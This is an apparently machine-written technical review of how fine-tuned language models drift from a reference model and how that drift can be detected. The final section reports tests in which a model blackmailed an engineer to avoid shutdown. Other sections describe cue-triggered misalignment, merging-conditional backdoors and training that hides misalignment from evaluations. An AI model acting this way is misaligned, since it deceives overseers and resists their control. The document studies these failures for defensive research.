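A pretrained reference model imitates the people who wrote its training text. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that staying close to such an imitation doesn't keep a model close to the people. Suppose people never take some action, but the imitation gives it a probability of one in 22,000 because there wasn't enough training data to rule the action out. The imitation is excellent by the usual standard, since the KL from people to imitation is only 0.00005 nats. If a fine-tuned model always takes the action, its KL to the imitation is 10 nats, but its KL to the people is infinite.

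Their main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that mixes the predictions of every possible computer program, halving a program's weight for each extra bit of length. This is Solomonoff induction, which no real computer can carry out.

1. Take any program that imitates people well. A slightly longer program imitates them in the same way until some event happens for the first time, and from then on pursues reward.
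2. Until that event, the two programs make identical predictions, so no amount of training data can favour one over the other.
3. If the extra instructions take *n* bits, the longer program keeps about 2^(−*n*) of the weight of the shorter one. Switching to its behaviour costs at most about *n* bits, or 0.69*n* nats, for the rest of the system's life.

With *n* = 100, the total is 69 nats, or less than 0.0001 nats per token over a million tokens. The instructions must describe the event, the reward and a target level of reward, so the theorem matters most when all three are simple. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that haven't happened yet, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this improves the limit extraordinarily slowly.

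They looked for a similar effect in a real model, Mixtral-8x7B. An agent played a teacher in a conversation with a student, also played by Mixtral, and earned more reward when the student's replies sounded more positive. A hard limit kept the agent's total KL from Mixtral at 10 or 20 nats for a conversation of 256 tokens. Under the 20-nat limit, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then often said nothing too, which the reward program scored as neutral (0.5 out of 1).

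Most of the agent's KL came from the first few turns. Once a conversation contains several empty replies, Mixtral itself predicts more of them, so continuing adds almost no KL. In longer conversations with the same limit on total KL, empty replies were at least as frequent, although the KL per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should monitor the total KL of an answer instead of its average per token. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it rated the original model above the 20-nat agent 89% of the time.

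The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows that an agent can steer an imitator into a simple pattern while diverging little from it, but not that the best way to earn reward is generally simple. Mixtral also isn't the idealised imitator that the theorem assumes. A chat model is even further from that ideal, because safety training deliberately lowers the probability of some behaviour that pretraining left possible.

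As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference model. It gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the people assigns. If three plausible models give an action 1%, 0.1% and zero, the reference gives it zero, so a policy with finite reverse KL from the reference can never take it. When the plausible models disagree, these lowest probabilities add up to less than one, and the system uses the remaining probability to ask a person for help. Cohen and colleagues left open how to build a practical version.

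In a LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one reader objected that imitation fails as soon as people want an AI to do something they couldn't do themselves. Curing malaria, for example, might require steps no human would have taken. The paper accepts this limitation and aims for performance that is moderately better than human and not catastrophic. Another reader compared the silent teacher to adversarial images, where tiny changes to the pixels fool a classifier, and suggested checking whether summaries of a conversation look normal, not just its individual tokens.

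### What weight penalties leave free

L2-SP doesn't depend on a choice of prompts, but how tightly it limits behaviour depends on how sensitive the model is to changes in its weights. If *g* is the gradient of a bad answer's log-odds with respect to the weights, a small weight change *d* shifts the log-odds by about *g*ᵀ*d*, which is at most ‖*g*‖ × ‖*d*‖ in size.

If a model has 7 billion weights and every entry of *g* has size 0.0001, moving every weight by 0.00001 in the direction that favours the bad answer raises that answer's log-odds by 7 and its probability from 0.1% to 52%. The weight distance is only 0.84. Moving each weight by the same amount in a random direction gives the same distance, so L2-SP penalises both moves equally, but the effects of the random move mostly cancel and the log-odds change by about 0.0001.

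Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues apply the same kind of limit to systems whose actions are numbers with random noise added, in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). To first order, the average action can move no further than the weight distance times the size of the action's derivative with respect to the weights. They caution that their argument doesn't carry over directly to language models, which choose between discrete tokens.

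Unlike an average KL, L2-SP does not give rare prompts less weight, but nobody can compute ‖*g*‖ for a trigger phrase they don't know. EWC lacks this advantage because it does not constrain weights that have no effect on the model's outputs for the prompts used to estimate the Fisher information. If the developer uses 1,000 prompts, a situation that arises once in 10,000 prompts has a 90% chance of being absent, and then no penalty strength λ will protect the weights that matter only in that situation.

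### What averaging leaves behind

Averaging weights shrinks a change but doesn't remove it. Suppose that logits change linearly with the weights, and that fine-tuning moves a bad answer's log-odds from −4 to +8. The table shows the probability of the bad answer after interpolating between the reference and fine-tuned weights. A soup also averages the log-odds, so the table also applies to a soup of four models in which some have the change and the rest behave like the reference model.

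| Mixing weight *t* | Models in the soup with the change | Log-odds | Probability of the bad answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 of 4 | −4 | 1.8% |
| 0.25 | 1 of 4 | −1 | 27% |
| 0.5 | 2 of 4 | 2 | 88% |
| 0.75 | 3 of 4 | 5 | 99.3% |
| 1 | 4 of 4 | 8 | 99.97% |

Interpolating halfway removes half of the change in log-odds but leaves the bad answer at 88%. Bringing it below 5% would require a mixing weight under 0.09, which would also discard most of the useful things the model learned. Interpolation works better when training has barely made the change. If the log-odds had moved from −4 to 0, the halfway model would give the bad answer 12% of the time instead of 50%.

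Averaging the weights of four models into a soup shrinks a change that only one model has, but that change can still matter, as the 27% shows. A change that all four share stays at full strength, so a developer who wants a soup to cancel unwanted behaviour needs runs that differ in their data as well as their random seed.

Real networks aren't linear, and this can help or hurt. Suppose the change in log-odds is 12 times the product of two weights that both start at 0 and end at 1. Halfway, the product is only a quarter, so the bad answer's probability is 27% instead of the 88% a linear change would give. But averaging two models can also produce bad behavior that neither had. If one model has changed only the first weight and the other only the second, both products are zero and both models give the bad answer 1.8% of the time, while their average has a product of a quarter and gives it 27%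 of the time.

### Letting the reference model move

All the limits so far assume a fixed reference model, but some developers replace it during training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a run of 10,400 steps that replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) gives the usual reason, which is that as a model moves away from a fixed reference, the KL term can dominate the loss and slow learning. Resetting the reference brings the penalty back to zero.

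Each reset also forgives all earlier drift. With a reward *r* and penalty strength β, the best model after one round is proportional to *p*₀*e*^(*r*/β). Using that model as the next reference multiplies by *e*^(*r*/β) again, so after *m* rounds

$$p_m(y)\propto p_0(y)\,e^{m\,r(y)/\beta}.$$

This is the optimum for a single round with penalty strength β/*m*. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) and Ackermann and colleagues derive the same kind of equivalence.

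Take a bad answer that starts at one in a million and earns 1 more than every other answer, with β = 1. Against a fixed reference, its best probability is 2.7 in a million, however long training lasts. With resets, its odds grow by a factor of 2.7 every round:

| Rounds | Probability with a fixed reference | Probability with a reset after every round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0003% | 0.0003% |
| 5 | 0.0003% | 0.015% |
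| 10 | 0.0003% | 2.2% |
| 14 | 0.0003% | 55% |
| 20 | 0.0003% | 99.8% |

In each round, the model moves at most about 0.12 nats from its latest reference. The KL values from all rounds add up to about half a nat, but the final model is nearly 14 nats from the original. The sum of small KL values therefore does not bound the total change.

Real rounds usually stop before they reach the optimum, which slows the drift. The drift also depends on the strength of the penalty. *DeepSeek-R1* used β = 0.001, a penalty so weak that, at the optimum, even a fixed reference would allow almost any answer with a higher reward. In such a run, resets mostly affect how quickly the model moves.

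Weight distance adds up more predictably, because the total can't exceed the sum of the steps. Twenty-six moves of length 0.1 end at most 2.6 from the start, or about 0.5 if they are all at right angles. Resetting the reference can still remove a limit that a fixed one would impose. Suppose each round of training moves the weights by 1 in the same direction, and the developer then interpolates halfway back to the reference. If the reference is always the original model, the interpolated model stays within 1 of it, but if each interpolated model becomes the new reference, the distance from the original reaches 5 after ten rounds and keeps growing. With EWC, recomputing the Fisher information after each round would protect whatever the latest model does, including any faults it has picked up.

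Practical advice on resets is divided. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to failures in reinforcement learning, recommends against resetting the reference if its purpose is to preserve the original model's abilities, and suggests strengthening the penalty or stopping earlier instead. Ackermann and colleagues found that resets produced better summaries in a model trained to summarise text. They attribute this to resets steering training towards regions where small changes in the weights hardly affect the reward, and where the reward model is more accurate. Their result does not show whether the model kept its refusals or other old behaviour. A developer who uses resets can still measure the KL to the original model throughout the run, and stop when it passes a fixed limit.

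## Experiments on drift that ordinary tests miss

Researchers have trained models that pass the standard tests for misalignment but misbehave when a prompt resembles their training data. The results show what kind of drift an anchor would have to prevent and how hard that drift is to detect, although the researchers did not set out to compare anchors.

### Misbehaviour that depends on context

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested three remedies for emergent misalignment. The first mixes harmless examples into the harmful training data, and the second trains on harmless examples afterwards. The third, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction to the training examples that asks for the bad behaviour. The model can then learn to misbehave on request instead of in general, and the developer leaves the instruction out at deployment.

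The researchers asked each model the usual eight open questions, both in their ordinary form and with a cue from the training data added. For the first experiment, they wrote 6,000 recipes in which only the fish dishes contained a poisonous ingredient. GPT-4o, trained on a mixture with 20% poisonous recipes, gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions and scored as well as the original model on TruthfulQA. But 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip, and 4.3% when the user wanted to make quick money in the maritime industry. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to several ordinary questions even when the mixture had only 10% poisonous recipes.

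The next experiments used insecure code and ordinary helpful chat. The cue was an instruction, placed before the conversation as a system prompt, to format the answer as a Python string. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers with this prompt. In the last row of the table, users in the training data asked for insecure code for teaching purposes, and the cue was a note that the answer was for a class.

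| Training | Model | Misaligned, ordinary questions | Misaligned, with a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% chat | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% chat | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% chat | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% chat | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 43.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 chat examples | GPT-4o | near 0% | 0.41% |
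| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | near 0% | 7.1% |

Diluting the insecure code from 90% to 20% of the data hardly changed how GPT-4o behaved when the cue was present. DeepSeek-V3.1 showed the same pattern with both insecure code and bad security advice, where the cue was a request to explain things to a complete beginner.

Training on good chat afterwards worked much better, removing nearly all the misalignment both with and without the cue. With the cue, 0.41% of answers were misaligned, or about 10 in 2,400, compared with about 1 in 2,400 without it. This difference is probably real. The remedy may not be permanent, however. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to realign models almost at once, but this was largely because the good and bad answers differed in length. Once the researchers equalised the lengths, they could misalign and realign the models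 repeatedly.

Inoculation prompting left less predictable triggers. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Misalignment returned under harmless system prompts that did not misalign the original model, such as one telling it to be truth-seeking. In another experiment, 90 examples mixed with 3,000 harmless ones trained the model to answer as Hitler when a question specified a particular format. Without inoculation, it gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time in that format. Inoculating it with an instruction to adopt unexpected characters in roleplay nearly eliminated this in most runs, but repeating the instruction later raised the rate to almost 100%. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters could bring the persona back.

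The source of the training answers also mattered. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, using an inoculation prompt. When they repeated that prompt in testing, 11.6% of the model's answers to the open questions were misaligned if it had trained on its own wrong answers, and 21.6% if it had trained on another model's. Training on its own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B. In another comparison on those two models, conditional misalignment rose as the training answers became less probable under the original model. Improbable answers also tend to cause more forgetting, so the two problems may have a common cause.

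Dubiński and colleagues suggest that a model can fit harmful data by changing either its general tendencies or only its behaviour in similar contexts. Good examples from other contexts discourage the general change, but the model can still fit them while behaving badly in contexts that resemble the harmful data.

### What this implies for anchors

These three remedies change the data or the prompts and don't penalise distance from a reference model, so none of them is an anchor. Dubiński and colleagues left KL penalties out of their study, and there appears to be no published test of L2-SP, EWC or interpolation using the same pairs of questions.

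A KL penalty on general chat prompts might fail in the same way as mixing in harmless chat, because neither covers contexts that resemble the harmful data. A penalty on the harmful training prompts covers those contexts but also opposes the learning the developer asked for. Kaczér and colleagues applied the penalty to the harmful training prompts and removed most misalignment on unrelated questions, but they did not add cues from the training data to those questions. They also cite evidence that such protection is fragile, because misalignment spread again after a little further training without the penalty. Their best method overall, adding selected harmless examples, is a form of data mixing, so it could also leave misalignment that appears only when a cue is present.

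Early stopping is the closest thing to an anchor that researchers have tested this way, because a shorter run usually leaves the model nearer its starting point. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. Only two models became misaligned with both random seeds, and each had more than 200 billion parameters. In the seven runs that ended misaligned, the last checkpoint that did not differ significantly from the secure copy had learned an average of 93% of the coding task.

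On adversarial prompts, the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 did about as well as its secure copy, but the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained, misaligned model. Early stopping had therefore left some misalignment in Qwen that the ordinary test missed. It also worked less well on harmful medical advice. On the researchers' own alignment test, no model had a safe checkpoint that retained 90% of the improvement in training loss. Their more favourable figure, a 67% success rate, comes from TruthfulQA.

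Restricting weight updates may also fail to prevent a change that restricting activations prevents. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified a small set of directions in a model's activations that are linked to its persona. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning prevented broad misalignment, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. Removing the persona directions from the weight gradients instead had no effect. This does not test L2-SP, which penalises movement in every direction, but it suggests that methods that block weight updates in only a few directions may not prevent such changes.

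The Piggyback Hypothesis (June 2026) argues that the effects of narrow training spread through chat-template tokens, the fixed markers around each turn of a conversation. It proposes regularising the model at those tokens. Because the markers appear in every chat, a change tied to them could affect answers to any question. Regularising the model at these tokens might therefore limit general misalignment, but a change that depends on a separate cue, such as a Python format, could survive.

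### Whether merging removes unwanted behaviour

Weight averaging can dilute an unwanted change or pass it on. In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, Hammoud and colleagues (2024) found that common merging methods transferred misalignment along with expertise. They proposed adding synthetic safety data to the merging process so that it treats safety as another skill to preserve.

Later work used merging to repair models. In *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues interpolated between the weight changes from specialist training and those from safety training. The resulting models were safer and remained useful in their specialist fields. *SafeMERGE* merges the fine-tuned model with a safety-trained one only in layers where a cosine-similarity test indicates a departure from safe behaviour. Neither result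 shows whether a behaviour tied to a hidden cue would survive merging.

Developers can also subtract the weight change associated with an unwanted behaviour. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that strong subtraction often damages fluency and performance on other tasks. It also warns that the same arithmetic can remove safety training.

Moving towards the wrong reference can have a similar effect. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) interpolated two chat models back towards their pretrained versions. The chat models' safety scores on ToxiGen, a test of toxic text, fell to about the level of the pretrained models, while their scores on a test of hazardous knowledge barely changed. The paper argues that any such mixture must be at least as safe as the pretrained model. The results for these two models are consistent with that claim,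 but it isn't guaranteed in general, because the average of two nonlinear networks can behave in ways that neither does.

*When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) describes an attack that prepares models to refuse harmful requests individually but become unsafe when merged. Across nine language models and four merging methods, the merged models gave harmful answers up to 85.4% of the time. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) reviews other attacks, which plant in one model a behaviour that survives merging. Ordinary fine-tuning is unlikely to produce such carefully matched changes by accident, but a developer who merges models from outside sources still needs to test the merged model, even if each original model passed its own tests.

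### Comparing outputs on other prompts

A developer can look for hidden drift by measuring KL on prompts outside the anchor set. A random sample will probably miss a rare trigger, so the choice of prompts matters more than their number. The obvious choices are new questions that share the format, subject or wording of the fine-tuning data. For example, a developer who suspected the poisonous recipes would ask about fishing, and one who fine-tuned on insecure code would put ordinary questions in a code template.

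The original model's activations may help to find less obvious prompts to test. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) found that good behaviour learned in one context can transfer to another where it is harmful, and that the original model already represented the two contexts very similarly. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's activations on a question before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. A developer could therefore use the original model's activations to rank a large pool of prompts by their similarity to the training data, and test the closest ones first.

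Even with the right prompts, KL can be hard to interpret, because a harmless change of style can easily raise the per-token average more than a harmful change does. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a finding that alignment accounted for only about 3% of the total change in behaviour during this kind of fine-tuning, and that it deteriorated last.

A matched control helps separate the two kinds of change. Schreiber and Goldstein's copies trained on secure code are one such control, and Domingues and colleagues pair each harmful dataset with a harmless counterpart. If both copies have moved away from the reference in style but only one has a high KL on a particular group of prompts, that group deserves a closer look. In many real projects, though, the developer doesn't know which part of the data is harmful and so can't build a clean control.

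Another approach scores fixed pairs of good and bad answers. For each pair, the developer calculates how much fine-tuning has changed the model's preference for the bad answer:

$$\Delta S=\ln\frac{p(\text{bad})}{p(\text{good})}-\ln\frac{p_0(\text{bad})}{p_0(\text{good})}.$$

Measuring a model's preference between a fixed good answer and a fixed bad one can reveal a shift before the bad answer is common enough to appear in samples. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) used this measure on models trained on harmful medical, financial or sports advice. Each model's preference had shifted towards the bad answer on nine of ten held-out pairs. This was not a test of hidden drift, however, because the models already gave misaligned answers to 27% to 35% of ordinary questions, and the fixed answers came from one of them.

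Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, cite a related method that exposes rare behaviour by amplifying the difference between two models' logits. In its simplest form, the probability of each next token becomes

$$p_{\text{amplified}}(a)\propto p(a)\left(\frac{p(a)}{p_0(a)}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

If fine-tuning has raised a token's probability from one in a million to one in a thousand, amplification with α = 1 raises it to about one half. A tester would then see the token within a few attempts instead of about a thousand. Amplification helps reveal rare answers, but the tester must still supply a prompt on which the original and fine-tuned models differ.

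### Comparing activations

Minder and colleagues' own method can work without a relevant prompt. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 pieces of web text and recorded their activations halfway through the network. They then averaged the difference between the two models' activations at each of the first five token positions, and used one tool to translate this difference into related words. They also added a multiple of the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations as it answered unrelated questions, which exaggerated whatever it had learned. For example, a model trained on false facts about baking responded to a request for a joke with cake-making instructions.

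They gave these results to an investigating agent based on GPT-5, which could also put five prompts to both models. The agent identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 models, which included some with false beliefs, some with emergent misalignment and one with a hidden preference for cats. An agent with 50 prompts but no activation results did so for 39%. The first agent also earned a high grade for the details in 30% of cases, compared with 1% for the second.

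The method works because every training example shares a theme, and the model learns to represent that theme everywhere, even at the start of an unrelated web page. Mixing web text into the fine-tuning data weakens this effect. One web example for every ten training examples reduced the traces substantially. With equal amounts, no agent averaged above 2 out of 5, the level that counted as identifying the broad purpose. Mixing also made one small Llama model learn the false facts less well. That reduction was much smaller in the other two models tested, so the traces can fade while much of the learned content remains.

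This is a serious limitation for anchored models. Replay adds this kind of data, and a KL penalty on web text would probably make the two models' activations on it more alike. Either could remove the trace without removing a behaviour that appears only in other contexts. Minder and colleagues also found little or no trace of ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects. The 91% success rate therefore applies to narrow fine-tuning without an anchor, and a developer shouldn't expect it for a model trained on a broad mixture.

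### Inspecting the weight difference

The weight difference includes every change that fine-tuning made, whatever prompt would reveal it, but it is harder to interpret. One approach compares its direction with a direction *m* that is already associated with misalignment:

$$\cos(\Delta\theta,m)=\frac{\Delta\theta\cdot m}{\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert\,\lVert m\rVert}.$$

In principle, this method can detect a very small harmful component. If the harmful part accounts for 0.01% of the squared length of the change, the cosine is 0.01. In a model with 7 billion weights, a random direction would typically give a cosine of about 0.00001. But real weight changes are not random, and two harmless training runs may overlap because, for example, they share an answer format, so this method also needs a matched control.

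Schreiber and Goldstein cite work in which this comparison detected emergent misalignment during training without any behavioural tests, but the evidence covers only 7-billion-parameter models. The developer also has to know the harmful direction in advance, so a new kind of misbehaviour could go unnoticed. *An Emergent Mirage* found only limited evidence that emergent misalignment has a stable internal signature, which is another reason not to rely on a single direction.

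### When training covers the test itself

A test becomes less informative once developers train on similar cases. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic studied this with tests that give a model a goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases. Training it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well reduced this only to 15%. Training it on better-written answers, which explained the ethical reasons for the choice, cut the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of these answers cut it to about 1%.

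These gains did not carry over to a separate automated audit of other situations. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that such training is risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general. They report a similar pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that was trained on scenarios like the test. It almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations far from its training data it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

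In a different dataset, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice. Training on only 3 million tokens of this data matched the test result of 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, and the model scored better on the audit. More varied formats also helped. Adding descriptions of unused software tools to ordinary safety conversations made behaviour improve faster on tests where the model had to act on its own.

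These experiments changed the training data and did not test an anchor, but the same problem can arise with a KL penalty on alignment examples. The penalty directly lowers the KL on those prompts, so a low value there is weak evidence of low drift in other situations. A developer who uses such examples needs a separate test set that differs in format and setting as well as wording. It should include tasks with tools, since Dubiński and colleagues cite an experiment in which safety training removed misalignment from chat-style tests but left up to 70% of it on some tests of autonomous work.
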